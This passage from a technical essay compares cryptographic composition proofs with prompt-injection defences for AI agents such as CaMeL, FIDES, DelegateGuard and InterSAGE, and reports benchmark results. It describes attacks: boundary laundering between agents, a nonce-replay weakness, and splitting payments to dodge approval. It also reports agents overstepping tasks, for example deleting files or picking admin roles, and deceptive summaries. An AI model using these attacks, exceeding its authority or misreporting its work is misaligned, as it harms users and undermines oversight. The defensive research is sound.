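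Ran Canetti's universal composability, from 2001, demands a harder proof and gives a stronger result. The proof compares a real protocol π with an imaginary trusted service F that does the same job perfectly. For secure messaging, F would simply take a message from Alice and hand it to Bob. The protocol realizes F if, for every attacker A on π, there is a simulated attacker S on F such that no environment Z can tell the two situations apart:

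∀A ∃S ∀Z: EXEC(π, A, Z) ≈ EXEC(F, S, Z)

Here Z stands for the users and all other protocols, and it can communicate with the attacker throughout. EXEC is what Z observes, and ≈ means that no efficient program can distinguish the two sides with more than a negligible advantage.

The composition theorem states that if a larger protocol is secure when it uses F, possibly in many copies at once, it remains secure when π replaces every copy of F. The theorem requires each copy of π to have its own session identifier and to share no keys or other state with anything outside it. Proving that π can securely replace F can be difficult or even impossible. Canetti and Fischlin showed in 2001 that two parties can't achieve some basic tasks under this definition, such as committing to a hidden value, without some trusted setup.

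Real servers also break the rule against shared state, because they use one signing key for many sessions. Canetti and Rabin's 2003 extension, universal composition with joint state, allows this if the shared component behaves like many independent copies. For signatures, the component signs the pair (sid, m), where sid is the session identifier and m is the message. The recipient accepts a signature only if it contains the right identifier, so a signature from one session is useless in another.

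That rule would have helped Alice, whose monitoring device encrypted an attacker's text under the key she shared with Bob. If the device could have used the key only through an interface that added the device's identifier, its output could not have passed for Bob's reply.

These results rely on three conditions between them:

- Messages of one protocol can't pass for messages of another.
- Each session has a unique identifier, and the parties tie their messages to it.
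- Components use shared keys and other shared state only through a defined interface that keeps the uses apart.

Agent pipelines can already meet parts of these conditions for credentials and connections by using audience-bound tokens and signed handshakes. The conditions are harder to meet for text, because the theorems also assume that an honest party follows its rules exactly.

### Marking text by its source

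A tag protects an encrypted message because the attacker can't change a tag inside an honest party's encryption and the recipient always rejects a wrong tag.

The simplest equivalent in a context window is a delimiter. The host puts each email between two markers and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. A sender can type the closing marker, so the host has to remove it from the email or choose the marker at random. Role markers, the reserved symbols that separate the operator's, the user's and the tools' text, are harder to forge because a careful host never converts typed text into them.

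*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) lists further techniques. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text to make its origin clearer to the model, and sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after the untrusted text.

A host can therefore mark text in a way that a stranger can't forge, but the model still has to be trained to act on the mark. Developers train models to give the operator's and user's instructions priority over anything in a tool result. In one attack that Peters-Gill and colleagues reproduce, a web page contains a message to the AI assistant, written as if it came from the person who gave the assistant its task, with a request to send a link to somebody else first. Correct role markers would show that this text came from a web page, but the model could still treat it as the user's instruction.

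Tests with a fixed set of attacks can make such defences look much better than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports tests of 12 published defences using attacks adapted to each one. The defences included special prompts, extra training and filters to detect injections. Most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

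Newer models resist fixed attacks well. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested each model on 949 attacked tasks with no added defence, and attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Attacks succeeded only 2.1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but it completed just 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been unable to carry out the attacker's tasks rather than resistant to them.

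Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result of zero doesn't mean it is immune, citing a large public competition, published in March 2026, in which adaptive attackers had some success against every frontier model tested. Marks and training are still worth having because they take few resources and stop many attacks, but the stranger can send the invoice assistant as many differently worded emails as he likes.

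### A plan made before the mail is read

If a model can't reliably ignore instructions in an email, the host can keep the email away from the model that chooses the tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does this with two models and an interpreter:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a Python program that calls the tools, before any tool has returned anything.
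2. The interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable. The privileged model doesn't see the contents.
3. When the program needs a fact from free text, it passes the text to the quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and these records against the operator's policies, and blocks the call if they don't comply.

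The privileged model fixes the possible sequences of tool calls before the pipeline opens any mail. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. An email can still affect which branch runs, for example if the program pays only overdue invoices, but it can't add a branch.

For the invoice assistant, the privileged model might turn the request to pay this month's suppliers into this program:

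```
for mail in read_invoices(month="current"):
    bill = quarantined(mail, ["supplier", "amount", "account"])
    pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

Suppose the stranger's email also asks the assistant to forward the company's price list. This fails however persuasive the email is, because the program has no forwarding step and the quarantined model has no tools. But the program still pays the stranger, because the quarantined model correctly copies the account number from his invoice and the payment tool receives it. No model has been tricked, and control-flow integrity holds.

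A policy has to stop this payment. The program could look up the supplier in the company's register and take the account number from there:

```
    account = register(bill.supplier).account
    pay(account, bill.amount)
```

The operator then adds a policy that the payment tool accepts only account numbers that the register returned. A stricter rule that rejected every value influenced by email would block all payments, because the program found the register entry using a name from an email. ScopeGate's list of verified accounts would also stop the stranger, without tracking where the number came from.

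The amount still comes from the email, so the program also needs to compare it with a purchase order. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies, partly because the choice of policies would have affected the results. Their attack rates therefore measure how often attacks added or changed tool calls, not how often they put a wrong account number in a call the user wanted.

### What the separation costs

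AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these defences, has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, banking, travel and Slack. In the 2025 CaMeL paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also processed a little under three times as much text as the undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the performance as comparable.

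More recent results are less favourable. Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo by dividing AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under a coordinator. The change had little effect on undefended models. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack. Multi-CaMeL, the team's own extension, adds rules for messages between agents.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
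|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, refused tasks excluded | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, all tasks | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of seven to ten points. Stronger models clearly cope better with the restrictions, and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss for the strongest as modest. That seems generous for GPT-5.5, which lost nearly a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete. No attack on it succeeded in this benchmark even without the restrictions, so an operator would be giving up those tasks for protection against attackers who adapt.

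Performance losses were smaller on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, but even a strong model can lose a lot. With multi-CaMeL, GPT-5.5's score fell from 87.5% to 79.5%, and Fable 5's fell from 88.4% to 67.9%.

Most failures occurred because the program was already fixed when another step turned out to be necessary. If an invoice refers the reader to the supplier's online portal for details, an ordinary agent can open the portal, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the privileged model included that step in the program.

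In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested period returned data for a nearby one, and the coordinator's program used it without detecting the substitution. The invoice assistant could similarly check this month's invoices against last month's orders.

Setup also requires specifying the exact output format in every tool description, because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output without seeing an example. The team added these formats to both benchmarks.

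### FIDES and hidden variables

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*) gives the planning model access to more data. It attaches two labels to each piece of data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. A value made from several sources is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read it.

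In FIDES, the model plans one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. FIDES adds trusted tool results to the model's context. If a result would make the context less trusted, FIDES instead stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass this variable to another tool or have an isolated model process its contents.

The planning model can also inspect the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policies block any consequential action that follows. To make this less restrictive, FIDES can limit the isolated model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a short list. A policy may then allow the planning model to read the answer and still act. An attacker might cause a wrong answer to "Does this email contain an invoice?", but can't fit a new instruction into a yes or no. Costa and colleagues left this option out of the version they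 tested because few of AgentDojo's tasks needed it.

The table shows how many ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed. The ordinary planner in the third column has the same kind of policies as FIDES but no hidden variables.

| Setting | No policies | Policies, ordinary planner | Policies, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
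| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data recovers some of the tasks that the policies would otherwise block. The exception is travel, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble with the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. These are 2025 models, and the policies differ from CaMeL's, so the two sets of results don't show which design is better.

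The banking result is the most relevant to the invoice assistant. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a transaction. Costa and colleagues consider failure on these tasks intended, because reading the file makes the context untrusted. An assistant that pays whatever the invoices request does the kind of work FIDES is designed to prevent.

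Costa and colleagues report that the policies stopped every attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks, but the team inspected them and judged that none was a real violation. The team had labelled a field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels were right for those attacks, but a company has to label its data without knowing where the next attack will come from.

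The formal guarantee covers direct flows of confidential data. An observer who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about the data behind those choices. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would block almost any visible action once the agent had read confidential data.

### Two CaMeL agents

CaMeL's guarantee depends on the environmental assumption that the user's request is trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues violated this assumption by letting one CaMeL agent act as the user of another.

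They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants' details to Julie on Slack. It could call a database agent and a notification agent, and all three ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The database contained an instruction to send the details to an outside email address. The attack worked like this:

1. The database agent returned the records with the instruction among them. Its own program didn't change, because its privileged model never saw the records.
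2. The coordinator had the records summarized, also without showing them to its privileged model. Its program inserted the summary into a request to the notification agent.
3. The notification agent treated the whole request as its user's words. Its privileged model read the injected instruction and wrote a program that sent the Slack message and also the email.

Each agent's program followed only its own user's request. The team calls the failure "boundary laundering" because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to the next.

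They also prove this more generally. If a system has at least two agents, one of its tools returns untrusted data, and the agents can use any tool's result in a request to another agent, then some user request will let the untrusted data change an agent's plan. If the untrusted tool belongs to a coordinator, the coordinator can pass the tool's result to a subordinate. If it belongs to a subordinate, the subordinate can return the result to the coordinator, which can include it in a second request.

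Multi-CaMeL splits a request from one agent to another into a message, which the recipient's privileged model reads, and a set of variables, which it doesn't. The interpreter refuses any message that depends on a tool's output, and each variable is passed along with a record of its origin. This resembles Cortier and Delaune's tags, but ordinary software checks the separation, so it doesn't depend on a model following it.

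Across the five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the individual agents used boundary laundering. The 0.2% comes from attacks that were not written to exploit that weakness, so an attacker who targeted it would probably succeed more often.

The proof for multi-CaMeL covers agents arranged in a tree, where each agent has one parent and communicates only through calls and replies, so it doesn't apply to agents that share memory or message each other freely. The current interpreter also misses some indirect dependencies, so a variable can keep its trusted label even when its value depends on an untrusted condition.

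In the invoice assistant's case, the bookkeeping agent belongs to another firm, and the host can't verify whether that firm keeps the variables away from its planning model. The host can send instructions and data separately, but the guarantee holds only if the other firm keeps them separate.

### Authority tied to one task

The equivalent of a session identifier for an agent's authority is a permission that works only for the task in which the user gave it. *DelegateGuard*, a paper from October 2026, describes a program that runs outside the model and checks that a permission is used only for that task.

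When the user starts a task, trusted software issues a root grant. The grant specifies the agent that holds it, a purpose, the types of data the agent may move, the operations it may perform, the places it may send data, and how many more times it may delegate. An agent can create a child grant for another agent, but the child can't allow anything the parent doesn't. Before each action, DelegateGuard checks the action against the grant and confirms that nobody has revoked the grant or any of its ancestors.

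In the invoice assistant, the bookkeeping agent would get a child grant to read invoices and return its matches, but not to make payments. If the user cancels the task, revoking the root grant also stops the bookkeeping agent, even if it resumes an hour later with work in its queue. An ordinary bearer token would keep working until it expired.

The first benchmark had 45 attacks across five kinds of office workflow, each with a matching legitimate task. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, attempted what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 cases. DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. This result follows from the design, as the paper acknowledges, because each attack required something outside the grant.

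A second set of 26 attacks was harder to stop because most of them stayed within the agent's authority. Three leaked data through DelegateGuard, and the same three got past a plain list of allowed destinations. In ten other cases, an agent acted after its task had been cancelled or sent the wrong data to an allowed destination. The list allowed all ten, but DelegateGuard blocked them. A monitor that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak in the set of 26, but it also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

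In longer conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, leaks fell from 38 of 45 attacked workflows to 9, and all legitimate tasks succeeded. All nine remaining leaks occurred in code review, where the agent legitimately posts comments that outsiders can read. The paper's theorem about visible destinations implies that checking permissions alone can't prevent such leaks.

Each check takes one or two microseconds. The hard part is writing the root grant correctly. When the researchers added a single outside destination to it for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded with the same program.

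DelegateGuard also records whether a tool result, a stored memory or another agent's message influenced an action. This record could have helped with the stranger's email, but it is only for audits and doesn't affect whether DelegateGuard allows the action. A payment prompted by the stranger's email still passes if the grant allows payments to that account.

### Sessions between firms

DelegateGuard relies on one operator who controls all the agents' actions. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, published in August, propose a way to establish sessions between agents that belong to different organisations. A registry signs an identity card for each agent, which states the most that the agent may ever do. Two agents exchange signed random numbers, called nonces, and receive session tokens with the permissions

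S(session) = S(policy) ∩ S(A) ∩ S(B)

where S(A) and S(B) come from the two identity cards and S(policy) is what the agent receiving the request allows.

The intersection prevents an agent from borrowing a permission that only the other agent has, which rules out what Gallo calls a confused deputy. It also makes specialists less useful. If only the bookkeeping agent may read the purchase orders, the session excludes that permission. The company would then have to give the assistant the same permission so that it could ask the bookkeeping agent for help.

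Zou and colleagues claim that InterSAGE is safe under composition because its upper layers depend on the lower ones and never the reverse. A mistake in an access policy therefore can't widen the limits on an identity card. This is a sensible property, but it concerns how InterSAGE's own layers fit together and doesn't show that MCP and A2A remain secure when a host carries text between them. The paper leaves detailed proofs and performance tests to later publications.

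The published steps for opening a session show why those proofs are needed. Each agent signs only its own nonce, not the other agent's name or nonce. If the assistant opens a session with a malicious agent, that agent could forward the assistant's signed nonce to the bookkeeping agent within the 60 seconds it is valid, and the bookkeeping agent would find a genuine signature from the assistant.

The session's shared secret is a hash of the two nonces and the two signatures, all of which are sent in the messages, so the malicious agent could compute the secret too. Nobody has demonstrated this attack, and a full specification may prevent it. The usual fix would be to sign both names and both nonces, following the same principle as Canetti and Rabin's rule for signatures.

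Even a correct version would not stop the stranger. Zou and colleagues exclude prompt injections that lead an agent to misuse its legitimate permissions, which they regard as a failure of the model, not the protocol. InterSAGE would record the fraudulent payment in a signed log, so the company could prove which agent made it, but the listed log fields don't include the text that prompted it.

The table sets out what it takes to meet each condition in an agent pipeline.

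| Condition | Agent counterpart | Can software enforce it? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages of one kind can't pass for another | Delimiters, role markers and training to rank instructions | It can protect the marks, but can't make the model respect them | Little to run, but adaptive attackers beat most published versions |
| Shared state has a defined interface, within one agent | CaMeL's fixed program or FIDES's hidden variables | Yes for the choice of tools; the values need policies that somebody writes | With CaMeL in each agent, GPT-5.5 completed 73.2% of MultiAgentDojo's tasks instead of 86.6% |
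| Shared state has a defined interface, between agents | Multi-CaMeL's separate channels for instructions and data | Yes, if the agents form a tree and all of them comply | GPT-5.5 completed 66.0% |
| Each session has a unique identifier, under one operator | DelegateGuard's grants for a single task | Yes, within the limits of the root grant | Microseconds per check, plus the work of writing and reviewing grants |
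| Each session has a unique identifier, between firms | InterSAGE's session tokens | Probably, if the signatures cover both parties | A shared registry and permissions that both agents must hold; no measurements yet |

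## Where the analogy holds and where it fails

The comparison with network protocols is strongest for an agent's credentials and weakest for how a model reads text.

### Where the comparison holds

A component can pass its tests because the test environment contains something that the real one lacks. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports a clear example. The researchers gave coding agents harmless tasks and counted how often an agent also did something nobody had requested, such as deleting unrelated files. Some prompts included a sentence stating what the agent was authorized to do. In the paired scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt included this sentence, but did so at a rate of 17.1% when it was removed. On every base model they compared, removing the sentence raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points.

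When a team tests with the declaration, every environment e it tests in the formula P ∥ e ⊨ φ contains that sentence, which few real users would think to write. The team might still conclude that the agent works out the limits of its task by itself.

Siu and colleagues describe a similar problem with memory. An agent sees an administrator's credentials while debugging and reuses them four days later for an unrelated job. Benchmarks that clear memory between tasks can't detect this.

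The analogy also holds when a failure passes through a shared resource. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, gave agents an email thread in which a colleague made two requests. The user had authorized one, an internal action such as creating a ticket, but not the other, a message to someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of 100 such scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed her approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models' rates fell to zero.

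Nobody attacked these agents. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that authority for one request carried over to the other because both arrived in the same thread. Running the two requests in separate threads would test this.

Some harm is visible only when actions are examined together. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an agent copies a sensitive file into a repository and later gives every user on the machine full access to that repository. Each step can serve the task, so a check on individual actions passes both, but together they expose the file.

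Some failures in a combined system, however, are not composition failures. Yang and colleagues call an effect "inherited" if it stays largely unchanged when the connection is removed, "amplified" if the connection makes it more likely or more harmful, and "composition-induced" if it appears only in the combination. Lessons from protocol composition help little with inherited effects, such as a model's general tendency to follow stray instructions.

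The analogy holds best for access tokens and version selection, because these are ordinary protocols. Both sides are programs with fixed rules, and a server can reject every token that names the wrong audience. Repairs from the protocol literature therefore need little adaptation.

Even here, the old standards have gaps when applied to agents. Zou and colleagues point out that OAuth starts from a human user who authorizes an application, whereas when two agents interact, both are software and may exist only briefly. A TLS certificate ties a key to a domain name, so it can show that the invoice assistant has reached the bookkeeping firm, but not who built the firm's agent or what code that agent runs.

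### Text without a grammar

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a problem web developers have dealt with. In SQL injection, a website builds a database command by pasting in something a visitor typed, such as a name. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by another command, the database may run that command. The standard fix is a parameterized query, in which the program sends the command and the name separately, so the database treats the name as a value whatever it contains.

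In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A database executes instructions and stores data, so it treats the two differently. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it, the model processes the request and the hidden instruction in the same way. Training a model to rank instructions, or marking which text is data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have.

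David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks developers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

His argument applies to current models and doesn't rule out a future design that could separate the two kinds of text. It also applies to the model rather than the whole pipeline. CaMeL's interpreter does something like a parameterized query when it keeps an email in a variable, away from the model that chooses the tools.

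But a better parser might not be enough either, because the same sentence can be an instruction in one context and information in another. "Please pay by Friday" is an instruction if the user wants the invoice paid and information if she wants it summarized. Siu and colleagues define an instruction as any input that caused an action, but they acknowledge that influence is a matter of degree.

### A small chance, many times

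Cryptographic proofs also allow for failure, but at rates too small to matter. An attacker who makes a trillion guesses at a 128-bit key has about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of finding it. Attacks on models succeed often enough for repetition to matter, as it did with the assistant's stored note. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. POODLE succeeded only once in 256 tries, or 0.4% of the time, and that was enough to break SSL 3.0, but a defense that held prompt injection to the same rate would be considered good.

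Real attempts are rarely independent, which can change the answer greatly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, with automatic review of its actions, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, about 45% of the scenarios would work at least once in ten tries. But the 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios (7%) or as many as 42 (58%). An attacker may therefore gain little from resending the same email and much more from trying new ones.

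None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action before it runs. Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, which gives roughly a 34% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The attacks had also been optimized against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how these models would fare against an attacker who adapts to them.

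In POODLE, the victim's browser sent the requests automatically, but the stranger has to email a company that may be watching, so each attempt might reveal the attack. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need to refine his attack. A company that investigates the first failure can keep the number of attempts small.

### Intentions, extra actions and changing models

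Protocol designers can write their goals as formulas. Authentication, for example, requires the client and the server to have matching records of who took part. Nobody has a comparable formula for what a user means by "pay this month's suppliers".

Siu and colleagues again rely on an idealised function, this time to judge whether an action serves the user's objective. Real systems approximate this function with, for example, another language model. In one of their examples, a cooking assistant that is supposed to order ingredients also buys a frying pan because the recipe recommends it. They count this as a departure from the task, but they say a debugging agent that extends its work to related security libraries is still doing its job. Both judgments seem reasonable, but it would be hard to turn them into a rule for deciding new cases.

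Protocol proofs also assume that an honest party follows its rules. A language model can depart from its task even when there is no attacker. *SNARE* (2026) tested four coding agents with five models and found unauthorized extra actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks. The scenarios were designed to elicit this behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. Anthropic gives two examples from its staff's use of Claude Code, both of which auto mode stopped. In one, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control. In the other, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

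The component under test may also change while its name stays the same. A TLS version number refers to a fixed specification, but a model or an AI product can behave differently after an update. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Codex's automatic review after the tests, which could change the results.

Even an unchanged model can give inconsistent answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a model classified what each of ten difficult tools can do, ten times per tool, and five of the tools received different action labels across runs.

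### When merging sources is the task

In the TLS renegotiation attack, the server joined the attacker's data to the victim's request. The repair could prevent this without taking anything useful away from honest users. The invoice assistant, however, has to combine the user's request with text from outsiders, because it learns what to pay from that text.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The claim may be true, so an agent that ignores all such claims will refuse legitimate refunds, but one that believes them all will pay anyone who makes the claim. Detectors don't solve this problem, because the email needn't contain anything that looks like an attack. Two of Meta's injection classifiers performed close to chance at distinguishing emails that claimed authority from otherwise identical ones that didn't.

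They prove that the trade-off is unavoidable when two situations look the same to the agent after all its checks. Suppose the request is genuine in one and false in the other, and the agent acts with probability p. It can't use a different p in each, so

P(attack succeeds) + P(genuine request refused) = p + (1 − p) = 1

No training or policy can make both terms zero. The proof doesn't show that such pairs exist in every system, because that depends on what the agent can verify. An email about a supplier's new bank account may look the same whether the supplier or the stranger sent it. A model that reads the email more carefully may not help, but calling the supplier on the number already on file provides evidence to distinguish the two cases.

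### Treating the model as part of the adversary

Many of these objections are much weaker if the proof doesn't rely on the model. The proof can assume that the attacker fully controls the model, as Dolev and Yao assumed for the network.

Let H be the deterministic software around the model, including the host and the programs that check policies and tokens. The theorem then has the form

H ∥ M ∥ e ⊨ φ, for every model M and every environment e in E

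Here M can request any tool call at any time. Surapani and colleagues take this approach and do not treat the agent planning the work as an inherently trusted decision-maker. An enforcement point outside the model has to check each call against the policy and the authority the user delegated. David C similarly advises assuming that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the model can use.

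For the invoice assistant, φ might be that payments go only to accounts in the supplier register. If H checks every payment, φ holds whether the model is the strongest available or a cheap fallback. The table shows how this approach deals with the objections.

| Objection | With the model treated as hostile |
|---|---|
| No grammar separates instructions from data | It no longer matters for φ, because the proof lets M follow any text |
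| Attacks on models often succeed | The proof already assumes that the attacker controls the model |
| A model can depart from its task by itself | The same limits apply |
| Models change under the same name | The proof covers every model |
| Intent has no formal definition | The problem remains, because someone has to write φ |
| The task requires merging sources | H can demand outside evidence, but the trade-off remains where none exists |

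This seems the right starting point for any agent that can spend money, but it leaves several kinds of harm.

A policy can allow a harmful action, such as an overpayment to a supplier on the register. Siu and colleagues make the same point about sandboxes, which can guarantee that an agent stays within certain limits but can't prevent misuse inside them. A series of permitted payments can also add up to a forbidden one. If the policy requires a second approval above $10,000, the model can split a $30,000 payment into four smaller payments that don't need it. H can prevent this by limiting the total, but only if somebody thought to include that limit.

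Another is a misleading summary. Suppose the model reports that every invoice matches its purchase order, and the manager relies on this when she approves a new supplier. The report is not a tool call, so H has nothing to block. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) tested whether people notice when a compromised agent deceives them. Only 8.6% of the 303 participants noticed across nine scenarios, and in some scenarios experts in the field were more susceptible.

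The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the work gets done. A model that never requests a payment satisfies φ. Protocol proofs often have the same limitation, since the attacker can block every message. It matters more here because the model takes the attacker's role in the theorem, and the company relies on that model to do its bookkeeping.

Finally, H has to stay as strict as it was in the proof, because the proof doesn't cover looser settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, since each new capability needs its own configuration. Users also loosen the rules. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands.

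### Three older comparisons

Some older ideas, such as type-flaw attacks, may fit particular cases better than protocol composition does. In a type-flaw attack, a program mistakes one kind of message field for another. In the Otway–Rees protocol, for example, an attacker can send part of Alice's opening message back to her, and she accepts the names and run identifier in it as her new session key. She also sent these unencrypted, so the attacker knows the key.

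This resembles a model mistaking the contents of an email for an instruction. The standard remedy is to label each field with its type, but a model may still treat text labeled as data as an instruction. The comparison helps even less with a false account number, which is in the right field and has the right type.

In cross-site scripting, an attacker posts a comment that contains a program, and other visitors' browsers run it with those visitors' logins. This closely resembles how the stranger acts with the user's authority by adding text to something she reads. But David C groups cross-site scripting with SQL injection, because browsers also handle code and data differently. A website can encode the comment so that the browser displays it without running it.

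Information-flow control fits the context window best because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a sentence is an instruction. But according to Siu and colleagues, tracking information through a neural network is an open problem, which is why FIDES has to treat the model's whole context as untrusted once untrusted text enters it.

The comparison with protocols remains more useful than information-flow control for failures where a server accepts another service's token or a client falls back to an old version of MCP.

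### Human approval and undoing mistakes

Agent systems also have protections that network protocols mostly lack. They can ask a person before acting, and can sometimes undo what they did.

People are not very good at spotting dangerous actions when asked to approve them. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught only six commands that auto mode missed. Anthropic published these results when it made auto mode the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects.

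Yan's participants, who worked outside the software industry, did better. They supervised a simulated assistant that tried to take 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the out-of-scope actions. Most let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only about a third let it read private messages. Plain descriptions and a short session may have helped.

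In a second group, a model decided which actions needed approval. It correctly referred all seven to the participants, who still approved 46% of them. A third group wrote rules in advance but chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140, and blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. These results come from one author's simulation study, and some people in the third group joined after random assignment had ended.

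Users might pay more attention if they had fewer, larger decisions to make. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of proposed plans. They may reject many of those plans because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they notice more dangers.

The wording of the approval prompt matters too, because a compromised agent can describe a harmful action as routine. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes tying each approval to the action's exact effect and having trusted software display that effect, and uses Tamarin to check the protocol. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the prompt should show the combined consequence of several actions. This is transcript binding again, and it should carry over well to agent pipelines.

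In the invoice assistant, the host would show the manager the account number it is about to send to the payment server, and any later change to the call would cancel her approval. She still has to know whose account it is. The host can help by showing her that the supplier's registered account is different.

When an action can be undone, people have a second chance to catch a mistake. If the company holds payments to new accounts for two days, the attack succeeds only when the assistant is fooled and nobody notices in time. Someone who never saw the approval prompt can also raise the alarm, such as the real supplier asking about an unpaid bill. Similarly, a backup lets the company restore deleted files once someone notices they are missing. But if an agent has sent a confidential document to an outsider, the company can only ask the recipient to delete it.
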